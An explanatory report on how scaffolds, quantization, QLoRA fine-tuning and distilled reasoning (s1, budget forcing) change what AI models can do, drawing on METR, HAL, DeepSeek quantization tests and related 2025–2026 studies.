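By 2026, METR measured agents mainly by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In a February 2026 check, a METR researcher tested whether the scaffolds that AI companies sell would give longer time horizons than METR's own. The researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Anthropic's Claude Code and METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and METR's Triframe scaffold.

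ReAct is little more than a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before every action, several copies propose actions and several others rate them. Triframe then carries out only the top-rated action. Codex is also a simple loop, though with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code, the two commercial scaffolds, have much longer instructions than METR's, and each company tuned its scaffold for its own models.

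To judge how certain the differences were, the researcher redrew the set of tasks at random many times and recalculated the result for each draw (bootstrapping). Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon in Claude Code in 50.7% of the draws, which is about even. GPT-5 had the longer horizon in Codex in only 14.5%, so Codex was probably worse, if anything, but neither difference was statistically significant.

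The transcripts suggest why the commercial scaffolds did no better. Their makers designed them for work alongside a person who checks in, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who was not there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its four-step plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of trying another approach. A shortage of tokens does not seem to be the cause, since quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The researcher did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, so a gain large enough to matter in practice remains possible.

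### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records what each run costs and whether it succeeds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaderboard's first release, which included 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000 in total. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Most models ran in a scaffold built for each benchmark. On some benchmarks they also ran in a generalist scaffold, which has the model take every action by writing Python code.

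Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. They equate this with roughly two years of progress in models, because the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance typically falls about tenfold each year.

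Specialist scaffolds helped on average, but not consistently. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, which combines web search with reasoning, switching from the generalist scaffold to one called Open Deep Research improved some models and made others worse, more expensive or both. After the switch, any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order in the ranking. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in the benchmark's own scaffold tended to do worse than others in Claude Code.

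The claim that scaffolds explain more than models comes from a regression. Gundlach and colleagues converted each accuracy $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The benchmark and the price of the run alone explained about 52% of the variation in this value. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's.

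The researchers list several caveats. All the gains are measured against one generalist scaffold, and the alternatives would have looked far better if that baseline had lacked tools. A specialist scaffold may fit its benchmark so closely that it would help little elsewhere. The data cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds are improving, and can't separate the effects of tools, memory and instructions. Claude Opus ran and reviewed the analysis under the researchers' direction, and they call the result a first pass.

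The regression also makes it hard to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the benchmark, because most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. It also holds price constant, and since larger models usually cost more, it attributes some of their advantage to price rather than to the model. The result supports the narrower claim that, among runs that cost the same, the scaffold predicts the score better than the model does.

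### Why the two results are compatible

METR gave its agents 8 or 16 million tokens per task and counted only successes, so a scaffold that does the same work with a tenth of the tokens scores no higher. The leaderboard does show that difference. Similarly, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several coding scaffolds on two models and found that the gap in accuracy between nearly every pair was too small to distinguish from zero. The scaffolds did differ in cost, delay and how they failed, and some kept developers waiting through turns in which the agent did nothing.

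Some large price gaps, though, can reflect the model as well as the scaffold. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 while Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, with a two-point difference in accuracy. The two models also have different prices.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that the generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons that used the same model in both scaffolds. This finding and the hundredfold saving from specialist scaffolds can both hold, because Gundlach and colleagues compared the lowest price at which each scaffold reached a given accuracy, and the cheapest way to reach it may use a different model in each. A specialist scaffold that costs more to run with any one model can still save a lot of money if it lets a cheap model match an expensive model in the generalist scaffold. The lowest price is the relevant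 one for the public capability floor, since a user with a fixed budget can choose both the model and the scaffold.

The baselines differed too. METR started from scaffolds that already worked well, and extra features may add little after that point. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that an agent can do nothing without a loop and tools, that a few basic tools then raise its success rate steeply, and that further work mostly improves safety and convenience. Consistent with this, mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, scores about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), it also outscored Claude Code on research tasks when both used Claude Opus 4.7.

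METR also needed one scaffold for many kinds of task (69 families in the 2026 check), while each specialist scaffold on the leaderboard serves one benchmark. Specialisation clearly helps on the leaderboard, where Kapoor and colleagues found that task-specific scaffolds beat the generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a set of coding problems. It can also produce false gains. One scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included some of the test's own examples in its instructions. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the scaffold from the analysis.

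A third experiment suggests that general scaffolds can matter as well. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) fixed his hypotheses in advance and ran five closed models in three general scaffolds. The first was ReAct, the second separates planning, acting and rating, and the third writes a full plan before acting. On the harder GAIA questions, the choice of scaffold changed Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

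The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points when those runs are counted as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than it would be in normal use.

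Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but his results did not show this. Scores on SWE-bench do suggest it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the narrower range covers fewer scaffolds and two different models, and scores near the top have less room to vary.

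Attempts to say whether the model or the scaffold matters more have given conflicting answers:

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models on HAL, with price held constant | Scaffold explains more |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) | Entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard | Median spread of 15.6 points across scaffolds for one model, 12.0 across models for one scaffold |
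| *MASEval* (2026) | Models of similar capability in three frameworks | About equal |
| *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), citing Bandel and colleagues | Closed models across several environments | Model explains more |

How important models and scaffolds appear depends heavily on which ones a researcher includes. Including one very weak model makes models look important, and including one broken scaffold does the same for scaffolds. Teams also put different amounts of effort into their SWE-bench entries. When a team resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, the scores typically differed by about 5 points.

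A finding about one model-scaffold pair may not carry over to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led re-analysis of HAL and a second collection of benchmarks, estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of model-scaffold pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, for rankings of models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1, because the uncertainty comes from having tried only two or three scaffolds. METR's February check covers two models in two scaffolds each, so it is good evidence about those four pairs and weaker evidence about scaffolds in general.

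Agents with equal scores can also differ in which problems they solve. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems and the five together solved 184, but all five solved only 52 of the same problems. Part of the increase from 147 to 184 comes from having five tries, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The small overlap still suggests that different scaffolds help the same model solve different problems.

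### Open-weight models in automatically improved scaffolds

The experiments above mostly used closed models. Among open-weight models, the choice of scaffold hardly affected Kimi K3's coding scores, but DeepSeek V3 ranked far better on GAIA in HAL's generalist scaffold than in Open Deep Research. The largest measured gains on open-weight models come from newer work in which an AI agent rewrites the scaffold.

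Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, built such a system for routine office and software work. A strong closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the full logs of a small model's failed attempts, diagnoses the failures and edits the scaffold. The system then reruns the tasks, keeps the new version if it scores better, and repeats the process until it has spent $20. Yang and colleagues did this for three open-weight models on seven tasks. They ran each search three times, kept the best version, and tested it on examples that the search had not used.

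| Model | Average success, generic scaffold | Average success, rewritten scaffold | Cost per task, rewritten scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.06 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 89.7% | Not tried | $1.74 (generic scaffold) |

In one task, approving budgets, the agent collects equipment requests, looks up prices and company policy, and replies to each manager. Gemma succeeded 75% of the time in a generic scaffold with many tools. After 23 rounds of editing, the scaffold gave Gemma a step-by-step plan and fewer tools, and blocked duplicate messages to the same person, which had trapped the model in loops. Gemma's success rate rose to 98.3%. Gemini succeeded 97.3% of the time in the generic scaffold, at about thirteen times the cost.

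The low starting scores exaggerate how much Gemma improved. On a task about finding anomalies in sensor data, its success rate rose from 5% to 99.4% with a scaffold that cut more than 40 tools to seven, replaced a database tool whose long outputs overwhelmed the model, and gave it the table naming scheme. Gemma could evidently analyse the data already, but the generic scaffold had prevented it from doing so, much as the repeated search query did in the *Blow Out* example. The gain is still real for a company that wants to automate this task, since nobody could have got 99.4% from Gemma with the generic scaffold.

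Yang and colleagues also found limits to the method, which worked best when every instance of a task followed the same procedure. When they mixed more kinds of procedure into two of the tasks, the success rate with optimised scaffolds fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. Ministral, the weakest model, gained the least, and nothing on some tasks, because a scaffold can't supply coding skill or the ability to handle long texts. A scaffold tuned for one model did not work as well with another, so a developer has to repeat the search after changing models. The developer also needs a set of example tasks with answers that a program can check. Yang and colleagues used 100 examples for most tasks, which many small organisations would find harder to supply than the $60 for three searches.

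Whether such scaffolds extend a model's abilities or only make it more consistent is the question Kim and colleagues set out to answer. They compared success on a single attempt with success on at least one of $k$ attempts. If a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time, its expected score over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. A scaffold that raises the success rate per attempt to 50% adds 45 points to the single-attempt score but under 4 points to the 64-attempt score. If the model never solves the task, more attempts don't help, and only a scaffold that makes the task possible will raise either score.

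They tested this with open-weight models from 2025 and scaffolds that a coding agent had optimised. On a test of predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, the new scaffold raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, by 25 points. This put it 16 points ahead of the 120-billion-parameter version in the original scaffold. With 64 attempts, the gain shrank to 3 points, and the smaller model fell 4 points behind the larger one. It solved seven problems that it had never solved in the original scaffold, but no longer solved four that it had. Most of the single-attempt gain came from solving the same problems more often.

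Scaffolds had more room to help on tasks with tools, because a better query can bring in information that the model would otherwise never see. On HotpotQA overall, Qwen3-8B in its optimised scaffolds beat Qwen3-32B in the original one on single attempts. It remained behind on the hardest questions, including in all 40 scaffolds that one search produced. With 128 attempts, it reached 71% to 73% on these questions, compared with 71% in its old scaffold and 78% for the larger model. The gain was larger on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. The optimised scaffolds raised GPT-OSS-120B from 83% to between 89% and 92% on the hard tasks after 128 attempts, about what it reached when allowed to reason for longer.

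More consistent success is still valuable to the public. Most people run a task once and have no automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they can't make up for an unreliable model by trying 64 times. Someone who can check answers easily, for example by running a program's tests, gains less from a better scaffold because retrying already provides much of the benefit. In either case, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B did more in 2026 than in their earlier scaffolds, with no change to their weights.

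Papers on other automated methods report smaller but broader gains. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which introduced the optimiser that Kim and colleagues used, reports that a scaffold found for olympiad-level maths raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. This suggests that some improvements transfer between models, unlike those from the scaffolds that Yang and colleagues tuned to each model's faults. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports gains of 9 to 10 points on three general agent benchmarks, including harder software problems than those in SWE-bench Verified. But when Kim and colleagues reused their text-classification scaffold on three new datasets, it solved fewer problems than the original on all three over 64 attempts.

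These methods can improve scaffolds without a skilled engineer, but the better results have relied on strong models to do the editing. Yang and colleagues tried a cheaper Gemini model as the editor, and the resulting scaffolds were worse, even though the budget allowed more attempts. Part of the improvement in small open-weight models therefore came from a closed model that its owner can withdraw or restrict, although the finished scaffold keeps working without it. *Self-Harness* (2026) removes this dependence by having the model that runs in the scaffold also propose the edits. Developers can also train an open-weight model to work inside its scaffold, as the makers of the coding model Composer 2 did with Kimi K2.5.

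## Quantization: running large models on smaller machines

A better scaffold doesn't help someone whose computer can't hold the model. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the model fits in less memory. Volunteers and small companies publish quantized copies of large releases for anyone to download. Quantization adds no new capabilities, so a copy is useful if it performs nearly as well as the original and more people can run it.

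### Rounding weights to a few levels

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take about 65,000 different values. A 4-bit number can take 16 values and a 2-bit number only 4. Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks, finds a scale $s$ for each block, and stores every weight $w$ as a whole number $q$ of steps:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q.$$

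A block might contain the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.70. At 4 bits, $q$ runs from −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.1 works. The software stores 1, −3, 0 and 7, and the model later computes with 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0.7. At 2 bits, $q$ runs only from −2 to 1, so the largest weight needs a scale of 0.7, and the other three all round to zero.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains the formats used by llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary processors and modest graphics cards. Its file format, GGUF, packs the weights together with the information needed to load them. The oldest 4-bit format stores a 16-bit scale for every block of 32 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. Because the weights in a block share a scale, one large weight can ruin the precision of the whole block, so smaller blocks give better results. A newer family, marked K, groups 256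 weights and compresses the scales as well. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the approximate number of bits and the M stands for the medium-sized variant.

The usual approximation is that rounding errors are spread evenly across a step of width $\Delta$, which gives them a variance of $\Delta^2/12$. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and so roughly quadruples the variance. As more bits are removed, the damage grows slowly at first and then very quickly.

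Rounding some weights also harms a model much more than rounding others. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen et al., 2025) cites earlier research finding that a few "super weights", concentrated in one type of layer, have an outsized effect on the whole model. Other weights hardly matter for most uses. In *NariQ*, Doyeob Kim (2026) compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose output layer has a row of weights for each of 248,320 possible tokens. Only about 13% of those tokens appeared in the text the model wrote for his tests. He gave the rows for likelier tokens more bits but kept at least 2 bits for the rest, because 1 bit made the model worse on text with rare tokens, such as multilingual text.

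### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes.

| Bits per parameter | 32 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 8 | 32 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 4 | 16 GB | 500 GB |
| 2 | 8 GB | 250 GB |

The model also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. The cache grows with the text, and quantizing the weights doesn't shrink it. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for the cache at 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software (a gibibyte, GiB, is about 7% more than a gigabyte). It also assumes that a typical 4-bit file takes 0.54 bytes per parameter. On these figures, a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 25 GiB, which is too much for a graphics card sold as 24 GB but fits on a 32 GB one. If the model reasons for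 20,000 tokens, the cache alone takes about 15 GiB, and the model no longer fits on either card.

A trillion-parameter model does not fit on any single card at any of these settings, but llama.cpp can keep most of the weights in a computer's main memory. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, claims on its download page *Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 GGUF* that the model runs at 5 or more tokens a second on a machine with 16 GB of graphics memory and 256 GB of main memory. This is plausible, because at 2 bits the computer has to read about 8 GB for each token, to cover K2's 32 billion active parameters, and a desktop that reads 80 GB a second could therefore produce at most ten tokens a second. At 5 tokens a second, though, a 10,000-token answer takes over half an hour. For the later Kimi K2.6, Unsloth offers a 340 GB file, about 2.7 bits per parameter, and claims over 40 tokens a second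 on a system with 350 GB of memory.

### DeepSeek at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Zhao and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company China Unicom, ran the most thorough tests of a very large release. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 each have 671 billion parameters, published at 8 bits. Each model's weights alone exceed the 640 GB of memory on a standard server with eight 80 GB accelerators. Many organisations wanted their own copy because DeepSeek's service was often overloaded or privacy rules kept their data in-house.

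The researchers compressed the models with llama.cpp, added a version of R1 from Unsloth, and made their own 3-bit version. In one group of layers, their version keeps about three-quarters of the weights at 3 bits and the rest at 4 or 6 bits. They then ran nine benchmarks covering maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The table gives average scores, with memory measured for texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

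| Version | Average bits per parameter | File size (GiB) | Memory per accelerator, of eight (GiB) | R1 score | V3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 | About 625 | Too large | 83.5 | 70.1 |
| Standard 4-bit | 4.82 | 377 | 71 | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| Standard 3-bit | 3.81 | 298 | 61 | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues' 3-bit | 3.59 | 281 | 59 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| Standard 2-bit | 2.91 | 228 | 52 | Not tested | 61.5 |
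| Unsloth's 2-bit | 2.70 | 212 | 50 | 82.6 | Not tested |

The losses down to 3 bits are too small to rank the versions with confidence. One of the nine benchmarks, a maths competition called AIME, has only 30 questions, and R1's scores on it had margins of error of 3 to 6 points. But the standard 2-bit version of V3 is clearly worse, and the loss was even larger when the researchers repeated the test on an updated V3, whose average score fell from 76.7 to 65.9.

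Unsloth's 2-bit file is smaller than the standard 2-bit file and lost only a point. It keeps the most important layers at higher precision, as Zhao and colleagues' 3-bit version does. But the researchers tested the two 2-bit files on different models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the method. Even so, within months of release, an organisation with one server could run R1 at close to its published quality, which it couldn't have done with DeepSeek's own files.

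Kurt found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Its average over five benchmarks was 69.5 at 16 bits, 69.2 in a good 4-bit format, and between 65.5 and 68.8 in three 3-bit formats. The choice among 3-bit formats mattered more than going from 16 bits to 4. Without a graphics card, the 4-bit model generated 4.65 tokens a second and the 16-bit model 2.83.

There is less evidence for Kimi K3, partly because Moonshot had already reduced it to about 4 bits per parameter. One volunteer's file, *Kimi-K3 UD-IQ1_S GGUF*, takes up 330 GB, just under 1 bit per parameter. Its maker reports that it matches the full model's 94.5% on short programming problems but scores 79.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the full model's 85%. The maker had not yet published the method. Unsloth ran its own 1-bit version at 36 tokens a second on four Nvidia B200 accelerators,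 far fewer than the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends. It demonstrated the model by having it write an animation of a bursting aquarium, and one user replied to the announcement asking for proper benchmarks across bit widths instead.

### Long reasoning and agent tasks

Tests with short questions can miss damage from quantization that shows up in longer tasks. On MMLU, the standard 2-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 88.1% to 84.3%. On AIME, where each answer needs many steps of working, it dropped from 38.3% to 15.4%. Small errors accumulate over many steps. If compression adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, the model avoids such mistakes in 90% of 10-step tasks but only 22% of 150-step tasks.

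Unsloth's tests of DeepSeek-V3.1 show a similar effect on programming exercises. When the model answered directly, it scored 71.6% at full precision, 68.4% at 3 bits, 65.8% at 2 bits and 55.7% at 1 bit. When it reasoned first, it scored 75.6% at 3 bits, 66.7% at 2 bits and 57.8% at 1 bit. Reasoning raised the score by about 7 points at 3 bits, but by only 1 or 2 points at the lower precisions.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that stronger quantization generally lowers accuracy and also lengthens the chain of thought, with the most overthinking at settings such as 3 bits. Some answers reach the length limit before they finish. In one check reported by *QDA* (2026), this happened to 12 of 191 answers from a compressed model, compared with 3 from the original.

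Agent tasks are even longer. A DeepSWE task takes about 150 tool calls on average, and a typical run has 92,000 tokens in context. Kim points to a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on AIME, compared with 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. In Unsloth's published results for many versions of the model, files of around 4 bits solved about 90% as many tasks as the original, and no file of 3 bits or fewer solved more than 72% as many.

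Quantization can damage an agent even when its score barely changes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found no visible difference in success. But the share of calls to nonexistent tools rose from 19.5% to 38.3% in the 4-bit agents. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, which gave the agents enough room to recover. A company that runs an agent with less room for error would notice the extra failures.

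Small models can lose most of their ability to use tools at 2 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on tool-use tasks in Polish. Their success rates fell from 72% to 5%, from 46% to 15% and from 22% to 2% when they were quantized to 2 bits instead of 3. One typically invented an answer at the first step, while another ran on for thousands of tokens. Unsloth warns its users that 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B get stuck in loops, return empty answers and can't call tools reliably, though they keep their general knowledge.

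The point of collapse can depend on the quantization method, however. Kim argues that most methods choose what to preserve by testing on short passages from the web, which have little in common with an agent's work. He instead used recordings of the original model's own coding sessions, and counted errors only in the tokens the model wrote, not in the long files and program outputs it read. His 3-bit file solved 47 of 113 DeepSWE tasks, his 2.5-bit file 46 and his 2-bit file 33, compared with 44 for the original. The 3-bit and 2.5-bit files are 10.1 and 8.4 GB, compared with 55.6 GB for the original, which also includes a vision component.

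Kim tested his own files, on one model and with one attempt per task. He also used a different scaffold from Unsloth's, so their results aren't strictly comparable. A 16 GB card still can't hold long agent sessions, because the KV cache is too big. But the result is good evidence that earlier 3-bit files lost agent ability mainly because of how their makers chose what to keep, and that outsiders can recover it without retraining the model. Unsloth has since reported that a 1-bit file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 65.8% on DeepSWE, but gave no full-precision score for comparison.

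### Fine-tuning on one graphics card

Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. Ordinary training stores each weight, the correction to it (the gradient) and usually two running averages of past corrections. At 16 bits per value, these take up 256 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model.

LoRA, an earlier method, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone. It adds a small correction to each large table of weights, in the form of two thin tables $A$ and $B$:

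$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Training updates only $A$ and $B$, so only their weights need gradients and running averages.

The original weights still have to fit in memory. QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, stores them at 4 bits and trains the thin tables at higher precision. The computer converts each block of weights back to approximate 16-bit values when it needs them, uses them to calculate corrections, and applies the corrections only to the thin tables, $A$ and $B$. Because the tables are trained with the compressed weights in place, they can learn to partly offset the rounding. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for its 4-bit weights and about 2 GB for the thin tables and their training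 data, plus working memory. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB card.

QLoRA let individuals fine-tune models that had previously needed a server to train. The resulting adapter, a file of weight changes, is small enough to share easily. Individuals still can't do this with the largest releases. Kimi K2, for example, takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits. Developers also still need training data, which is often the harder part.

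### What runs on a consumer card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many months the best models that run on a good gaming computer lag behind the best in the world. Assuming 4-bit weights, its researchers calculated that the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's leading consumer card had 28 billion parameters in the period of the RTX 4090 and 40 billion with the later RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. They fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the strongest open models within those limits and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, then measured the average lag between the lines. It was 6 to 7 months on two question-answering benchmarks and a combined index, and 12 months in LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

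Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag longer in practice. The memory limit also assumes only 8,000 tokens of text, less than many reasoning models produce. The method applies no penalty for 4-bit weights, which seems fair for short questions but less fair for agents. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's index of its research on open models listed no update. Its newer estimates of the lag cover open models of any size, most of which don't fit on a gaming card.

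Better small models account for more of this progress than quantization does. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025. Both models use the same amount of memory at the same precision, so the 27-point gain came from better training. Models with 8 billion parameters improved from 26% to 61% over a similar period, and they fit on an RTX 5090 without quantization.

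Quantization lets the owner of a graphics card run a larger model. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an RTX 5090 can hold 40 billion parameters with quantization, but only about 11 billion at 16 bits. The closest sizes available for comparison are 14 and 32 billion. In April 2025, the two Qwen3 models of those sizes scored 60% and 67%, and a pair that DeepSeek released in January 2025 scored 48% and 62%. These gaps of 7 and 14 points equal roughly three to five months of progress at the rate 32-billion-parameter models have been improving. Quantization therefore brings a given level of capability to home users a few months sooner, but the improvement from year to year comes from new models.

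Where memory allows, a heavily compressed large model can outperform a small uncompressed one. On Zhao and colleagues' nine benchmarks, Unsloth's 2-bit R1 averaged 82.6, compared with 77.8 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 16 bits. The R1 file is over three times as large, so this helps owners of big machines more than owners of gaming graphics cards.

### Whether cheaper running adds capability

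Quantization raises the capability available to people with small budgets by letting them run models they couldn't run before. It doesn't raise the best score anyone can reach, since people with large enough machines could already run the original. The main possible exception is when someone uses the savings to attempt each task more times and keeps an answer that passes a check.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but Kim's figures allow a rough estimate. On one workstation card, his 3-bit file produced 89 tokens a second and his 2-bit file 112, so the 2-bit file could make about 1.26 attempts in the time the 3-bit file takes to make one. The 2-bit file solved 29% of the DeepSWE tasks. If every task had that same chance of success, 1.26 attempts would solve 35%, still below the 3-bit file's 42% in a single attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower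 than 35%.

Extra attempts look more promising when compression barely reduces quality. In Kurt's tests, 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3% on school maths, against 77.6% at 16 bits, and generated text 64% faster on a processor. A user could therefore make about five attempts in the time three used to take. For a problem that the model solves half the time, this raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 87.5% to 97%. With reasoning models, longer chains of thought would use up some of the time saved, especially at 3 bits and below.

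Extra attempts, like most of the scaffold gains, mainly make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Improvements in compression have a more lasting effect because they reduce the memory a released model needs for the same performance. Before Kim's work, the smallest file of Qwen3.8-27B that kept over 90% of its agent performance in Unsloth's tests averaged 3.8 bits per parameter, or about 13 GB. Kim's 2.5-bit file, made from the same Alibaba weights, matched the original in his own tests at 8.4 GB.

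## Adding reasoning to a model released before the technique was known

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a scaffold leaves them alone and quantization only rounds them. Outsiders can therefore use fine-tuning to add a technique that the original developer didn't have. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI previewed o1, which reasoned at length before answering and scored higher the more it reasoned, but did not publish its method. In January 2025, a team from Stanford and other American institutions reported giving the Qwen model much of the same ability with 1,000 examples and 26 minutes of training.

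*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the simplest recipe for adding reasoning to an existing model. Chain-of-thought prompting only asks a model to show its steps, while a model fine-tuned for reasoning does so unprompted, often for thousands of tokens, and goes back over its mistakes.

### Choosing 1,000 examples

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of maths problems from websites. The rest included science olympiad problems, law school admission questions, 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics, and 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms use in interviews. The team sent every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed reasoning model, and saved its reasoning (the "trace") and its answer. They then narrowed the pool in three steps:

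1. They dropped failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581.
2. They had two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt each question, and dropped any that either model got right. This left 24,496.
3. They sorted the remaining questions by subject, picked a subject at random, and picked a question from it, favouring those with long traces. They repeated this until they had 1,000 examples from 50 subjects.

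Muennighoff and colleagues exempted 384 examples from the later filters because they trusted the source datasets. Only 53.6% of the final 1,000 traces reached a correct answer, according to their automatic grader. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason through a problem, whether or not the answer was right.

The choice of training examples affected the model's score on the 2024 AIME maths competition. The model scored 26.7% before training, 36.7% after training on 1,000 examples picked at random, and 26.7% after training on 1,000 picked only for variety of subject. It scored 50.0% with the team's own selection and 53.3% with all 59,000 examples. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the last two scores are too close to show which was better, but training on the full set took 394 hours of computing on an H100 (an Nvidia accelerator), compared with 7 hours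 for the selection.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, so seven hours cost about $20. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16 bits, so the training took no more than $2.5\times10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly what Toolformer's fine-tuning had taken. The $20 leaves out the 59,000 requests to Gemini, the failed experiments and the researchers' time, which probably cost far more. Anyone repeating the work can avoid most of these costs, because the team published its examples and code along with the new weights.

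### Making the model think for longer

A reasoning model ends its thinking with a special marker and then gives its answer. Budget forcing is a rule in the program that runs the model, used to shorten or lengthen this thinking. To shorten it, the program inserts the marker early, and the model answers with whatever it has. To lengthen it, the program replaces the marker with the word "Wait" when the model generates it. The model continues from that word as though it had written it, and often checks its work. In one example, the fine-tuned model, s1-32B, counts the r's in "raspberry", gets two and begins to end its thinking. After the program adds "Wait", the model rereads the question and counts three.

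| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as released | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
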